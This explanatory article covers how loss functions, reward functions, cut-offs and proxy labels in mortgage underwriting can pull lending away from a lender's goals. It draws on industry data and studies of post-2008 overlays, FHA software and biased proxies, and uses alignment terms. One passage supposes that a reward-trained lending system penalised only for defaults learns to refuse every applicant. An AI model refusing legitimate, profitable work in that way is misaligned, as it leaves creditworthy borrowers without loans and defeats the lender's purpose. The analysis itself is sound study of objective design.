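# How a loss or reward function can override a business's goals: the case of mortgage underwriting

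## What a lending model is trained to do and what a lender wants

Mortgage underwriting means deciding whether to lend someone money against a house, and on what terms. Underwriters used to do this by reading each application, but software now does much of it. The software usually relies on a statistical model, fitted to records of past loans, that estimates how likely a borrower is to stop paying. To fit the model, engineers choose a loss function, which measures the model's errors, and run an algorithm that adjusts the model to make the loss as small as possible.

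A lender wants to make money on its loans, legally and over many years. The usual loss function doesn't include that goal, so a model with excellent predictions can still lead a lender to turn away profitable customers. Mortgages are convenient for studying this problem because much of what the loss function omits can be measured in dollars.

### From a past loan to a decision

Suppose a bank has records of 100,000 mortgages it made ten years ago. Each record contains what the bank knew at the time (the borrower's income, debts and credit history, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house) and a label, which shows whether the borrower later defaulted.

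A common definition of default is being 90 days or more behind on payments. By that definition default is rare, though the rate depends heavily on the pool of borrowers. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders. FHFA (2026) reports that 0.59 percent of the two companies' loans were in default at the end of March 2026, compared with 2.03 percent of all mortgages and 6.10 percent of those insured by the Federal Housing Administration. These are shares of loans in default on one date, not a borrower's chance of defaulting at some point over thirty years. A default also doesn't always cost the lender much, because many borrowers catch up, sell the house themselves or agree new terms. In the same quarter, the two companies had 25,413 foreclosure starts and only 3,739 foreclosure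 and third-party sales, though the two counts cover different loans, so their ratio isn't the share of foreclosures that end in a sale.

The model takes the facts from the application and produces a number between 0 and 1, the default probability. A standard loss function for this job is the log loss. Write p for the model's default probability. The loss on one loan is then:

- −log(p) if the borrower defaulted
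- −log(1 − p) if the borrower repaid

With natural logarithms, the loss for a predicted default probability of 2 percent is about 0.02 if the borrower repays and about 3.9 if the borrower defaults, so the loss function penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose two of 100 similar borrowers default. The average loss is 0.098 if the model predicts 2 percent for all 100, 0.149 if it predicts 10 percent, and 0.111 if it predicts 0.5 percent. The true frequency produces the smallest loss, so training pushes the model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the data. Predictions that match observed frequencies are called calibrated.

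The formula has no term for money. A default on a $90,000 loan with a large down payment counts the same as a default on a $900,000 loan with almost none, and a borrower who repays at a high interest rate counts the same as one who repays at a low rate.

To turn a model's probability into a decision, someone at the bank also has to choose a cut-off, the default probability above which the bank refuses a loan. If the model estimates an applicant's default probability at 3 percent, the bank will refuse the loan with a cut-off of 2 percent and approve it with a cut-off of 5 percent, even though the model is the same. Whoever sets the cut-off is deciding how cautious the lender will be, even if they think the choice is technical.

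Wherever the bank sets the cut-off, it will approve some loans that default (bad loans approved) and refuse some applicants who would have repaid (good loans refused). Statisticians call these errors false positives and false negatives, but authors differ on whether "positive" means a default or an approval, so the plain names are safer. Lowering the cut-off reduces the number of bad loans approved but increases the number of good loans refused. Bad loans approved are easier to notice because they appear in the accounts as write-offs with dates and amounts, whereas a good loan refused leaves no entry because the applicant never makes or misses a payment to that bank.

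The model described so far is a supervised one. It learns from past cases whose outcomes are already on file, so its outputs during training can't affect them. Other systems learn by acting. One of these would approve or refuse an applicant, receive a score for the result, and shift towards decisions that scored well. The formula for the score is the reward function, and training makes the total reward as large as possible. A lender could, for example, add the profit on each repaid loan, subtract the loss on each default, and award zero for a refusal. This method suits mortgages poorly because a borrower may default years after approval. The difference still matters, because a reward-trained system learns to make the lending decision itself, whereas a supervised model's output leads to a decision only once someone adds a cut-off.

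### How a mortgage lender earns its money

Many American mortgages come from independent mortgage banks, which take no deposits. They borrow for a few weeks to fund a loan, sell the loan, and start again. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA), the industry's trade body, surveys these firms together with the mortgage subsidiaries of ordinary banks. According to MBA's *Independent Mortgage Bankers Post Improved Net Production Profits in 2025* (2026), the average loan in 2025 had a balance of $371,965 and brought in $11,879. That revenue came from fees, the sale of the loan, and the "warehouse spread", which is the interest the borrower pays minus the interest the lender pays while it holds the loan. Making the loan cost $11,094, much of it commissions and pay, which left a profit of $785.

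The margin is thin and changes quickly. Average profit was $727 a loan in the first quarter of 2026 (MBA, 2026) and $973 in the second. After mortgage rates rose over the summer, the average became a loss of $30, according to *Independent mortgage banks slipped into the red during the third quarter* (Souza, 2026), which used the association's figures. The yearly average since 2008 is a profit of $1,031 a loan.

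Refusing a good loan costs a lender more than $785, because that figure is an average profit after rent and salaries that the firm pays whether or not it makes one more loan. When a lender refuses someone who would have repaid, it gives up nearly $12,000 of revenue and saves only the part of the $11,094 that it has not yet spent and could avoid, such as the loan officer's commission. It has already paid to process the application, and the association lists a fall in "pull-through", the share of applications that become loans, among the reasons costs rose in 2025. Similarly, in the third quarter of 2026, volume fell while the number of production staff per firm stayed roughly flat, so an average loss of $30 is no evidence that each additional loan lost money.

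Good loans also differ in how much they bring in. Rocket Companies (2026), one of the largest American lenders, reported a gain-on-sale margin for the third quarter of 2026 of 4.31 percent on loans it made directly to consumers and 0.15 percent on its correspondent business, which buys finished loans from other lenders. Before costs, that is about $16,000 on a direct loan of average size and $560 on a correspondent loan of the same size. Two borrowers with the same default probability can therefore be worth very different sums to the same firm.

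After the sale, a servicer collects the payments, passes them on and chases the late ones in return for a yearly fee. A lender can keep the right to that fee or sell it. Optimal Blue's *ARM share hits new high as October lock volume falls 19%* (2026), a data release from a mortgage software vendor, priced the right on a standard 30-year loan at 1.41 percent of the balance, or about $5,200 on the average loan. That was 5.63 times the yearly fee, which implies a fee of about a quarter of one percent of the balance. A borrower who refinances early ends that income without defaulting. As Souza noted, servicing income per loan more than doubled in the third quarter, partly because fewer borrowers paid off early. Counting both lending and servicing, 59 percent of firms made money that quarter, but only 44 percent would have without servicing.

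A bank that keeps its mortgages, by contrast, earns its income from interest each year. At the 7.15 percent rate that Optimal Blue recorded for late October 2026, an average-size loan would bring in roughly $26,500 in its first year, from which the bank has to pay its depositors and other funders.

### Who pays when the borrower defaults

When a borrower defaults on a loan the bank has kept, the bank bears the loss. This loss given default is the unpaid balance, plus missed interest and foreclosure expenses, minus the proceeds from the house and any insurance. It depends a good deal on house prices and on the share of the price the borrower put down.

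If the lender has sold the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, it normally doesn't bear the loss. Neither company deals with borrowers directly. Fannie Mae's *Summary of Significant Accounting Policies* explains that the company buys loans from lenders, places them in trusts and sells investors securities that it guarantees. It charges a guaranty fee for taking on the credit risk. When a loan goes bad, Fannie Mae can buy it out of the trust for the full unpaid balance plus accrued interest, so the investor is repaid in full and Fannie Mae holds the bad loan. It bought $8.0 billion of single-family loans this way in the first half of 2026, most of them delinquent, according to its second-quarter filing (Fannie Mae, 2026). Freddie Mac works similarly, and Freddie Mac (2026) describes how it transfers part of the credit risk to outside investors.

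Forced repurchase is one important way the loss can come back to the lender. When a lender sells a loan, it warrants that the loan meets the buyer's standards, such as that the income on the form is real and the appraisal is sound. If the buyer later finds that the warranty was false, it can require the lender to buy the loan back at par. Benzinga's *Walker & Dunlop Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) contains a recent example from commercial and apartment lending. Walker & Dunlop lost $1.15 a share in the quarter, mainly through write-downs and sales of assets tied to loans it had repurchased after fraud investigations by the two companies.

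The companies' quarterly accounts give total losses, which can't be converted into a loss per loan without the number of defaults. Freddie Mac's single-family write-offs, net of recoveries, were $116 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $73 million a year earlier, according to Freddie Mac's *Transcript* (2026). If a default permanently lost a quarter of the balance, the loss on the average loan would be about $93,000. A lender forced to repurchase that loan would lose as much as the average production profit on about 118 loans. The 25 percent is only an illustration, and a modest fall in house prices could change it considerably.

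Credit losses look much milder across a whole portfolio. In the second quarter of 2026, Fannie Mae set aside $226 million for credit losses in its single-family business, on net revenues of $6.3 billion. A year earlier, it set aside $737 million on slightly lower revenues. The provision can therefore change sharply from year to year, and it depends on house price forecasts as well as actual defaults. It also covers only borrowers who were approved. Fannie Mae's losses are low partly because it refuses some applicants, and no one can tell from those losses whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

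### Desktop Underwriter

Much of that screening happens in Desktop Underwriter, the automated underwriting software that Fannie Mae supplies to lenders. Fannie Mae also sets the standards for the loans it will buy. According to its *2025 Annual Housing Activities Report*, "a substantial majority" of its single-family purchases go through the software.

The lender enters the application and the applicant's credit report. The software assesses the risk factors together, checks the loan against Fannie Mae's eligibility rules, and returns a recommendation. A favourable recommendation means Fannie Mae will buy the loan on those terms, provided the facts on the application are true. If the recommendation is unfavourable, a human underwriter may still be able to approve the loan under the manual rules, and the lender can also look for another buyer or keep the loan itself.

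Risk affects the price of a loan as well as the recommendation. Fannie Mae bases its charges partly on credit scores, and in April 2026 it changed its rules to allow two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T, alongside the classic FICO score. A riskier applicant may therefore get a more expensive loan instead of a refusal, an option that a simple approve-or-deny cut-off doesn't provide.

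Lenders so far make less use of newer AI tools. The Mortgage Collaborative's *Volume growth from existing staff ranks as lenders' top priority* (2026) reports that in a June 2026 survey of the group's member lenders, 83 percent were evaluating such tools and 17 percent had put them into use.

Fannie Mae designs Desktop Underwriter and also bears most of the losses when the loans it buys default. The lender that makes the loan bears few of those losses, and it loses its fees if the loan is rejected. "What the lender wants" is therefore ambiguous when the loan will be sold. It is clearest for a bank that keeps its loans, because the bank both earns the interest and bears the losses.

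### Three terms from AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, have terms for the gap between the model's task and the bank's aim. A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for the goal that matters, as when a bank tracks 90-day arrears because it cannot observe lifetime profit on the day of the application. An implicit objective is the goal that a system's loss function, labels, data and cut-offs jointly serve, whether or not anyone chose it. Outer alignment is the match between the objective designers train a system on and what they want from it.

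A bank can have a perfectly calibrated model and still make lending decisions that don't match its goals. If a cautious manager rejects every applicant whose predicted chance of default is above half a percent, the bank is in effect putting the avoidance of default above almost everything else, even if nobody there stated that as the goal. The designers' goals may also be hard to express as one number, let alone through training labels that record only whether each past loan defaulted. When Fannie Mae prices and buys loans, for example, it has to weigh competition, its capital requirements, its housing mission and the liquidity of its securities, which it says often conflict.

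## How avoiding every bad loan leads to refusing good ones

A lender that judges itself only by its bad loans can always improve its record by lending less. The profit it gives up depends on how many of the people it refuses would have repaid, as a small example with invented numbers shows.

### One thousand invented applicants

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a bank for mortgages of similar size. The bank earns $9,000 on a loan that is repaid, loses $60,000 on one that defaults, and neither earns nor loses anything when it refuses an applicant. A perfectly calibrated model sorts the applicants into five bands, and the bank accepts or refuses each band as a whole.

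| Band | Applicants | Default probability | Defaults | Profit if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 0.5% | 2 | $3,462,000 |
| B | 300 | 2% | 6 | $2,286,000 |
| C | 150 | 6% | 9 | $729,000 |
| D | 100 | 12% | 12 | $72,000 |
| E | 50 | 30% | 15 | −$585,000 |

In band C, for instance, 141 borrowers repay and bring in $1,269,000, while nine default and lose the bank $540,000, for a net gain of $729,000. A sensible bank lends to safer bands before riskier ones, so it has six policies to choose from.

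| Who gets a loan | Profit | Bad loans approved | Good loans refused | Default rate among approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | $5.964m | 44 | 0 | 4.4% | 95.6% |
| A to D | $6.549m | 29 | 35 | 3.1% | 93.6% |
| A to C | $6.477m | 17 | 123 | 2.0% | 86.0% |
| A and B | $5.748m | 8 | 264 | 1.1% | 72.8% |
| A only | $3.462m | 2 | 558 | 0.5% | 44.0% |
| No one | $0 | 0 | 956 | none | 4.4% |

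A bank would have the fewest bad loans if it approved no one, but it makes the most profit by approving bands A to D. It expects 29 of those loans to default, though the 921 borrowers who repay bring in far more than the defaults lose.

A target much more reasonable than that can still be expensive. If the bank's managers want as many loans as possible with a default rate under 1 percent, they can approve only band A, since adding band B would raise the rate to 1.14 percent. Profit is then 47 percent below the best available. Part of that gap exists because the bank must approve or refuse each band as a whole. If it could also approve just 199 people from band B, the default rate would stay just under 1 percent and profit would be about 24 percent below the best available.

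Rewarding accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out to be right, leads to the opposite fault, approving too many loans. The most accurate policy is to approve everyone, which is the right decision for the 956 of 1,000 applicants who repay. Even in band E, 70 percent repay, so approving an applicant there is right more often than refusing. The bank would get a higher accuracy score by approving band E but lose $585,000 on those loans.

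Avoiding a default also costs the bank more as it refuses safer borrowers. When it refuses band E, it gives up $21,000 of earnings from good borrowers for each default it avoids, which is worthwhile because a default loses $60,000. The earnings given up per default avoided rise to $66,000 in band D, $141,000 in band C, $441,000 in band B and about $1.8 million in band A. Band D is only slightly profitable, and would earn nothing if a default lost $66,000. (The break-even probability of default, at which a loan's expected profit is zero, is about 13 percent with these amounts.) A manager who refuses band D therefore does little harm, but one who refuses bands B, C and D gives up almost half the profit.

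The safer bands have default rates like those of real borrowers. Credit scores, which run from 300 to 850, summarize how reliably someone has repaid past debts. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts (2026), a research and policy organization, 0.4 percent of borrowers with scores of 760 to 779 eventually defaulted on loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought between 1999 and 2024. Among borrowers with scores of 619 or lower, 6.5 percent did. These rates are close to those of bands A and C but, like Fannie Mae's credit losses, cover only people who got a loan.

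### The argument for refusing everyone

The case in which the bank approves no one rests on four premises:

1. The bank, or the algorithm it uses, adopts the policy with the lowest expected loss.
2. The loss is a fixed charge for each bad loan approved, and nothing else raises or lowers it.
3. A refused application can't become a bad loan approved.
4. Every applicant has some chance of defaulting.

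The second and third premises imply that refusing everyone has zero loss and that no policy can have a lower loss. The fourth implies that approving even one person makes the expected loss positive. Refusing everyone is therefore the only policy that satisfies the first premise. If the charge is c and applicant i has default probability pᵢ, the expected loss from approving a group of people is c times the sum of their pᵢ, which is smallest when the group is empty.

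Changing the size of the penalty, even tenfold, doesn't change which policy scores best. A better model doesn't either, because even the safe applicants it identifies have some chance of defaulting. To change the result, the bank has to reward repaid loans. With a $60,000 penalty, band A becomes worth approving once each repaid loan adds more than about $302 to the score.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the second premise is false of most default models. A model trained with log loss estimates each applicant's probability of default and doesn't refuse anyone. Training pushes these estimates towards the real default rates, so the model has no tendency to treat everyone as a likely defaulter. The common story, in which a model learns to avoid bad loans and so turns everybody down, is wrong about such models.

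With these models, the excessive caution arises after the prediction, when someone picks a cut-off or sets a performance target for the person who picks it. A manager whose bonus depends on keeping the default rate below 1 percent can have perfectly accurate probabilities and still approve only band A.

The prediction and the cut-off are easy to tell apart in TOTAL, the scoring software of the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures lenders against losses on loans to riskier borrowers. According to its parent department, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the FHA counts a loan as performing poorly if it defaults early and leads to a claim on the insurance fund. The FHA typically approves applications automatically if they score above a threshold, and a human underwriter can review those below it. *Quantifying the Tightness of Mortgage Credit and Assessing Policy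 Actions* (Goodman, 2017) also treats lending standards across the whole market as a choice of threshold. Very few borrowers would default in all circumstances or in none, so where to draw the line depends on how many defaults society will tolerate.

The four premises do fit a system that makes the decisions itself and learns from a reward that contains only penalties. Suppose such a system receives −60,000 for each default and zero for everything else, and starts by approving applicants at random. Approving an applicant scores −300 on average in band A and −18,000 in band E, while refusing one always scores zero, so training shifts the system towards refusing applicants in every band.

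The system learns to refuse band E fastest, because penalties are frequent there. Band A takes longer because 100 approvals there have about a 61 percent chance of producing no default, and until one occurs nothing in the reward favors refusal. A short training run could end with band A still approved. Once the system refuses everyone, it gets no more loan outcomes, and nothing in its later scores leads it to approve loans again. This is a deduction from the reward, not an experimental result, but it needs few assumptions beyond enough trial approvals in each band.

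### Lenders' extra rules after 2008

Lenders have to make loans to stay in business, but after the 2008 financial crisis many American lenders turned away borrowers whom Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or the FHA would have accepted.

Lenders added stricter rules of their own, which the industry calls overlays. Fannie Mae might accept a borrower with a credit score of 620, for example, while the lender insisted on 660. Goodman, of the Urban Institute, a research organization in Washington, attributes the overlays to three fears. Lenders worried that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would make them buy back a defaulted loan over some small error in the file. With FHA loans, they worried about the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its loss. Lenders had paid close to $5 billion in settlements under it. They also worried about the work of chasing late payments. In 2015, servicing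 a loan in trouble cost $2,386 a year, compared with $181 for one in good standing.

Lenders also checked each file much more slowly. An underwriter handled around 180 applications a month in 2002 and around 34 in 2015.

The FHA added a performance target that counted only defaults. It compared each lender's rate of early defaults with the industry average, and a lender whose rate was more than twice the average could lose the right to make FHA loans. Goodman notes that the firms that fund such lenders would stop doing so before that happened. A lender that served riskier borrowers, as the FHA often wanted, was more likely to exceed the limit even if it chose carefully among them. Because the limit depended on the average, each lender that tightened its standards also lowered the limit for everyone else. In August 2015 the FHA introduced a second measure that adjusted for the riskiness of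 a lender's borrowers, and promised to take no action against lenders that passed it.

*The Effects of Mortgage Credit Availability* (Laufer and Paciorek, 2017) traces how lenders' minimum credit scores rose. In February 2009, two large lenders, Wells Fargo and Taylor, Bean & Whitaker, began requiring at least 620 for new FHA loans. The average score on FHA loans rose from 663 that month to 692 in August. In January 2010, HUD set official minimums of only 500, or 580 for borrowers with a down payment below 10 percent, but announced that it would drop lenders whose default rates passed a set level. Wells Fargo and Bank of America then stopped buying other lenders' FHA loans with scores under 640. The official minimums had little effect because lenders were already making very few loans to people with such low scores.

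The lenders may have been maximizing profit under harsh terms, so this history doesn't prove that they were pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose a default in the invented example cost the bank $300,000, because it had to buy back the loan and pay a penalty. Band C would then lose about $1.4 million, and the most profitable policy would be to approve only bands A and B. From the outside, this bank would look just like one that cared too much about its default rate.

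Judging by the record on repurchases, the fear seems to have been at least partly excessive. In the worst year, 2007, Fannie Mae made lenders buy back only around 2 percent of its standard, fully documented 30-year loans, though Goodman's figure leaves out large settlements that covered many loans at once. By the time she wrote, repurchase demands on new loans were extremely rare, but the overlays had not disappeared.

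Lending by competitors to refused borrowers limited the harm less than one might expect. Gete and Reher (2016), in *Systemic Banks, Mortgage Supply and Housing Rents*, find that the largest American banks became more likely to deny applications, and that obstacles such as rules tying brokers to particular lenders kept new firms from filling the gap.

Lenders had made the opposite mistake a few years earlier. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, lenders in the late 1990s and early 2000s tried to make as many loans as possible, and almost 38 percent of new mortgages before the crisis required little or no proof of income. A lender that earns a fee on every loan and ignores defaults would approve all five bands. The later rescue of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac cost taxpayers roughly $190 billion, so there was good reason to fear bad loans after 2008.

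### Estimates of the mortgages lenders didn't make

The share of applications that lenders denied is a poor measure of how strict they were. Goodman points out that it was highest in 2007, when credit was loosest, because so many weak applicants applied. When standards are strict, people who expect a refusal don't apply.

The Urban Institute's researchers compared the number of mortgages in 2015 with the number in 2001, a year when they consider standards to have been reasonable. Loans to borrowers with credit scores above 700 fell by 1.4 percent, loans to those between 660 and 700 fell by 20.3 percent, and loans to those below 660 fell by 64.9 percent. The researchers assumed that, without tighter credit, loans to all three groups would have fallen by 1.4 percent. On that assumption, lenders would have made about 1.1 million more mortgages in 2015, including 911,000 to people with scores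 below 660. The estimated shortfall for 2009 to 2015 was 6.3 million mortgages.

Earlier versions of the estimate gave similar yearly figures. HUD (2015) reports 1.25 million for 2013 and about 4 million for 2009 to 2013, and a separate HUD article gives 5.2 million for 2009 to 2014.

The estimate's weakness is its assumption that demand moved equally in all three groups. Goodman calls the total "likely an overstatement" because some people with low scores may no longer have wanted a mortgage after watching friends and relatives lose their homes. Laufer and Paciorek similarly think the fall in lending to weaker borrowers partly reflects a poor job market. The MReport, a mortgage trade publication, reported that for one edition Urban's researchers gave a lower bound of 273,000 missing loans a year and an upper bound of 1.22 million, and thought the true number was closer to the upper bound.

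Laufer and Paciorek (2022) have a better way to separate supply from demand. People with credit scores of 618 and 622 probably want mortgages about equally, so a sudden drop in lending just below 620 must come from the lenders. The economists measured how these drops grew as lenders adopted minimum scores, and compared borrowers above and below the minimums over time. For people below the minimums, the tightening between 2008 and 2011 cut the chance of getting a mortgage in the next quarter by 0.5 percentage points, a large effect when the average chance was just under 1 percent. The effect had not reversed after four years. Across the market, though, they estimate that minimum scores reduced new mortgages by only about 2 percent.

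By comparison, Urban's 1.1 million would be nearly a quarter of the mortgages that lenders would otherwise have made in 2015. Laufer and Paciorek count only the effect of minimum scores, so their 2 percent leaves out borrowers whom lenders lost through slower checks or demands for more paperwork. It is the more reliable estimate of that one cause. Urban's figure is better read as an upper limit on the combined effect of all the causes.

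Not every missing mortgage was a good loan refused, either, since some of those borrowers would have defaulted. The Pew Charitable Trusts compiled figures on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac borrowers with credit scores of 620 to 699, which give a rough idea of how many. Of the loans made to these borrowers, 2.4 percent of those from 2000–2004 ended in default, as did 10.1 percent of those from 2005–2009. Both rates are below the 13 percent break-even probability in the invented example. But a default costs more when house prices are falling, so the 2005–2009 loans may well have lost money.

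Lending to people with middling credit scores has stayed low. Pew finds that lenders made 1.08 million home-purchase loans to borrowers with scores of 601 to 660 in 2000 and 293,000 in 2024. The number of people with such scores also fell, but far too little to explain the drop. Pew argues for modestly looser lending standards and accepts that they would lead to more defaults.

### Human underwriters and the FHA's algorithm

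*Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) studies a case in which the algorithm approved loans more readily than human underwriters did. In the usual mortgage example, a cautious algorithm refuses people whom a sensible banker would have approved.

From April 2013 the FHA's software could not approve anyone who had both a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43 percent of income, so a human underwriter had to review every such application. The FHA lifted that rule in August 2016. The algorithm didn't change in any major way during the study, so the researchers could isolate the effect of removing the compulsory review.

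The study used records of nearly all FHA-insured loans and covered home purchases in the year before and the year after the change. Before the change, between 8 and 9 percent of loans to low-score borrowers went to people above the 43 percent line. Five months after the change, nearly 37 percent did. Some of these borrowers would have got a smaller loan under the old rule, so the increase overstates how many loans the change added.

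To correct for that, Gao and colleagues estimated what would have happened without the change, based on borrowers with scores above 620, to whom the rule had never applied. Total lending to low-score borrowers was 10.3 percent higher than the estimate. When they repeated the exercise for August 2015, when the rule stayed in place, they found no comparable effect.

The extra lending came with no statistically significant rise in missed payments among similar borrowers, even in counties where unemployment had risen most. The researchers checked whether each borrower fell 90 days behind within two years, and compared the affected group with people who had higher scores or lower debts. But the affected borrowers were risky to begin with. About 14 percent of those with low scores and high debts fell 90 days behind, compared with about 6 percent of all borrowers in the sample.

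Lending more to a risky group raises the average risk even if the group gets no riskier. In a later draft, Gao and colleagues estimate that the change increased the dollar volume of FHA loans by 1.10 percent and the average delinquency rate by 1.61 percent, or about a tenth of a percentage point. The FHA could cover the added risk by raising its yearly insurance premium by 1.82 hundredths of a percentage point, but safer borrowers would also pay the increase.

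The paper discusses two main explanations for the extra loans. The application may already contain enough information to judge most of these borrowers, in which case the human reviews added little. Or lenders may have feared that the FHA would hold them responsible for a loan their own staff had approved, and felt safer when the FHA's software had approved it. Lending grew by 16 percent at banks and by 11 percent at other lenders, which fits the second explanation if, as the paper assumes, banks worry more about regulators. The human reviewers may therefore have been responding to the same fear of blame that produced the overlays.

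The study doesn't measure profit, so it can't show that the additional loans were worth making. Lending rose by 11 percent among White borrowers but only 1 percent among Black borrowers, and the authors attribute most of that gap to differences in demand for loans.

Automated underwriting doesn't always lead to more lending. Gao and colleagues cite a randomized experiment on car loans by Jansen and others, in which the algorithm approved fewer loans than human underwriters did, charged higher interest rates and had fewer defaults. In March 2019 the FHA partly reversed an earlier change by sending some applications with low credit scores and high debt back to human underwriters.

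## Where an unstated objective comes from

The lenders that added overlays after 2008 knew they were being cautious and could say why. A lender can also serve a goal that nobody there chose, because building a predictive model involves decisions that look technical but favor some outcomes over others. Engineers decide what the model will predict, how soon to measure it, and how to choose among candidate models. They can train only on the records the lender has. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these decisions, though mostly outside mortgage lending.

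### What the model predicts

A well-documented case comes from American health care, where many health systems give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. These programs are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined one such widely used algorithm. Unlike most outside researchers, they had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records.

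Ideally, a health system would enroll the patients who would benefit most. Those patients are hard to identify because nobody sees how the same patient fares both with and without the program. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and the algorithm's developers used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Both substitutions look reasonable, since sick people need more care and care costs money.

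The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. A score above the 97th percentile automatically marked a patient for the program. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients chosen for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

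Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally sick White patients. The algorithm's scores for Black patients were too low as a result, because a sick person who gets little care looks much like a healthy one in cost data. Across the whole sample, Black patients had 58 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients but cost only 12 percent more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits.

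*Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, a set of slides by Mullainathan, one of the paper's authors, reports that the algorithm's predictions of cost, its label, were well calibrated for both races. A developer who compared predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) argues that predicting a badly measured proxy is a distinct source of bias, harder to detect than others, and that it can arise in many fields besides health care.

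The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased, reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. HealthExec, a trade news site, reported that the bias fell by 84 percent when the researchers retrained the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost.

A mortgage lender makes a similar pair of substitutions when it uses repayment as a proxy for profit and 90-day arrears as a proxy for failure to repay. Suppose that in one group, four in five borrowers who fall 90 days behind eventually catch up, but in another group only one in five do. If both groups are equally likely to fall that far behind, a model trained on the 90-day label gives them the same default probability, even though late borrowers in the second group fail to recover four times as often. A bank with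 a single cut-off will be too strict with the first group or too lenient with the second.

### How soon to measure the outcome

Profit on a loan can take years to arrive, so lenders often judge decisions by something they can see sooner. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies the consequences of this at a British lender that paid its human examiners a bonus. The bonus formula worked much like a reward function.

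The lender's first loans were short-term and averaged about £290 at an annual rate of 663 percent, and 35 percent of them ended in default. The business was still profitable because borrowers in good standing could top up their loans after a month, and many borrowed again. Repayment of the first loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit per customer.

The bonus left out most of that profit. It rose with the number of loans an examiner made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The firm used this short horizon because examiners had a six-month turnover rate of 62 percent, so a bonus that depended on the profit from a customer over two years would have meant little to most of them.

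The economists used the way branches assigned applicants to find out whom the examiners were wrongly refusing. A blind rotation gave each new applicant to one of the examiners on duty. Foreign-born applicants who didn't speak English went to an examiner of the same background, but the rotation was random within that group. Strict and lenient examiners therefore saw similar applicants, and they could only approve or refuse a loan, not change its amount or interest rate. Yet an applicant's chance of getting a loan differed by 36 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient of the 254 examiners.

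Some people got a loan only because they were assigned a lenient examiner. Economists call them marginal applicants, and the difference in profit between lenient and strict examiners shows how profitable it was to lend to them. If examiners had been maximizing long-run profit, marginal applicants from every group would have been about equally profitable. Otherwise the firm could have earned more by approving fewer applicants from one group and more from another.

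| Marginal applicants compared | Difference in long-run profit | Difference in default on the first loan |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrant minus native-born | +£570 | −2.5 points (not significant) |
| Older minus younger | +£348 | −14.4 points (not significant) |
| Female minus male | −£10 (not significant) | −8.3 points (not significant) |

A marginal native-born applicant brought in £197, so marginal immigrants were nearly four times as profitable. The examiners were therefore much too strict with immigrants and older people by the firm's preferred measure. The measure that determined their bonus showed no statistically significant bias against any group, but it could have missed a bias because the margin of error on each default figure is more than 20 points in either direction.

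Dobbie and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an examiner approves a loan when b × β × E is at least t. E is the applicant's expected long-run profit, b reflects the size of the bonus, β measures how strongly long-run profit shows up in the short-run outcome for the applicant's group, and t is the examiner's own threshold. An applicant therefore needs an expected profit of at least t ÷ (bβ). If β is half as large for immigrants, perhaps because they more often miss an early payment and make it up later, an immigrant needs twice as much expected profit as other applicants to get a loan. If β were the same for everyone, the short horizon could still distort how much the firm lent, but it wouldn't favor one group over another.

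Other evidence supports this account. Immigrants and older applicants were more likely to default early than other applicants with the same expected long-run profit, but women and men did not differ. Prejudice is a less likely explanation because immigrants usually dealt with an examiner of their own background. Competition did not clearly reduce the bias against immigrants, which was about as large in London, where the lender had more rivals, as elsewhere.

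The firm preferred long-run profit, but in practice its incentives led it to avoid early defaults. The same timing problem applies to mortgages, since a mortgage can run for thirty years, while the FHA's target for lenders counted only early defaults. The amounts can't be carried over, because mortgages are far larger and cheaper loans. The profit figures also leave out the cost of making and servicing each loan, and the paper doesn't claim that borrowers were better off with more loans at these rates.

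### How engineers choose between models

Engineers usually train several models and keep the one that does best on past loans they held back from training. They often score the models by AUC, or "area under the curve". The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher default probability to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Credit analysts often convert the AUC into a Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUC − 1.

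Both numbers depend only on the order in which the model ranks borrowers. If an engineer halves every default probability, the order stays the same and so does the AUC, but a bank that keeps its old cut-off will approve people with up to twice the risk it intended to accept. The AUC also doesn't depend on the cut-off. The model behind the five invented bands has an AUC of about 0.84 whether the bank approves the most profitable bands or turns everyone away.

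The AUC also counts every wrongly ranked pair equally, whatever the mistake costs. Suppose 100 people apply for mortgages and ten would default. Model X ranks eight of the ten defaulters as the riskiest applicants and the other two as the safest. Model Y ranks 15 good borrowers as the riskiest, then all ten defaulters, then the other 75 good borrowers. The bank earns $9,000 on each repaid loan and picks the most profitable cut-off for each model.

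| | AUC | Profit if a default loses $60,000 | Profit if a default loses $90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.80 | $690,000 | $630,000 |
| Model Y | 0.83 | $675,000 | $675,000 |

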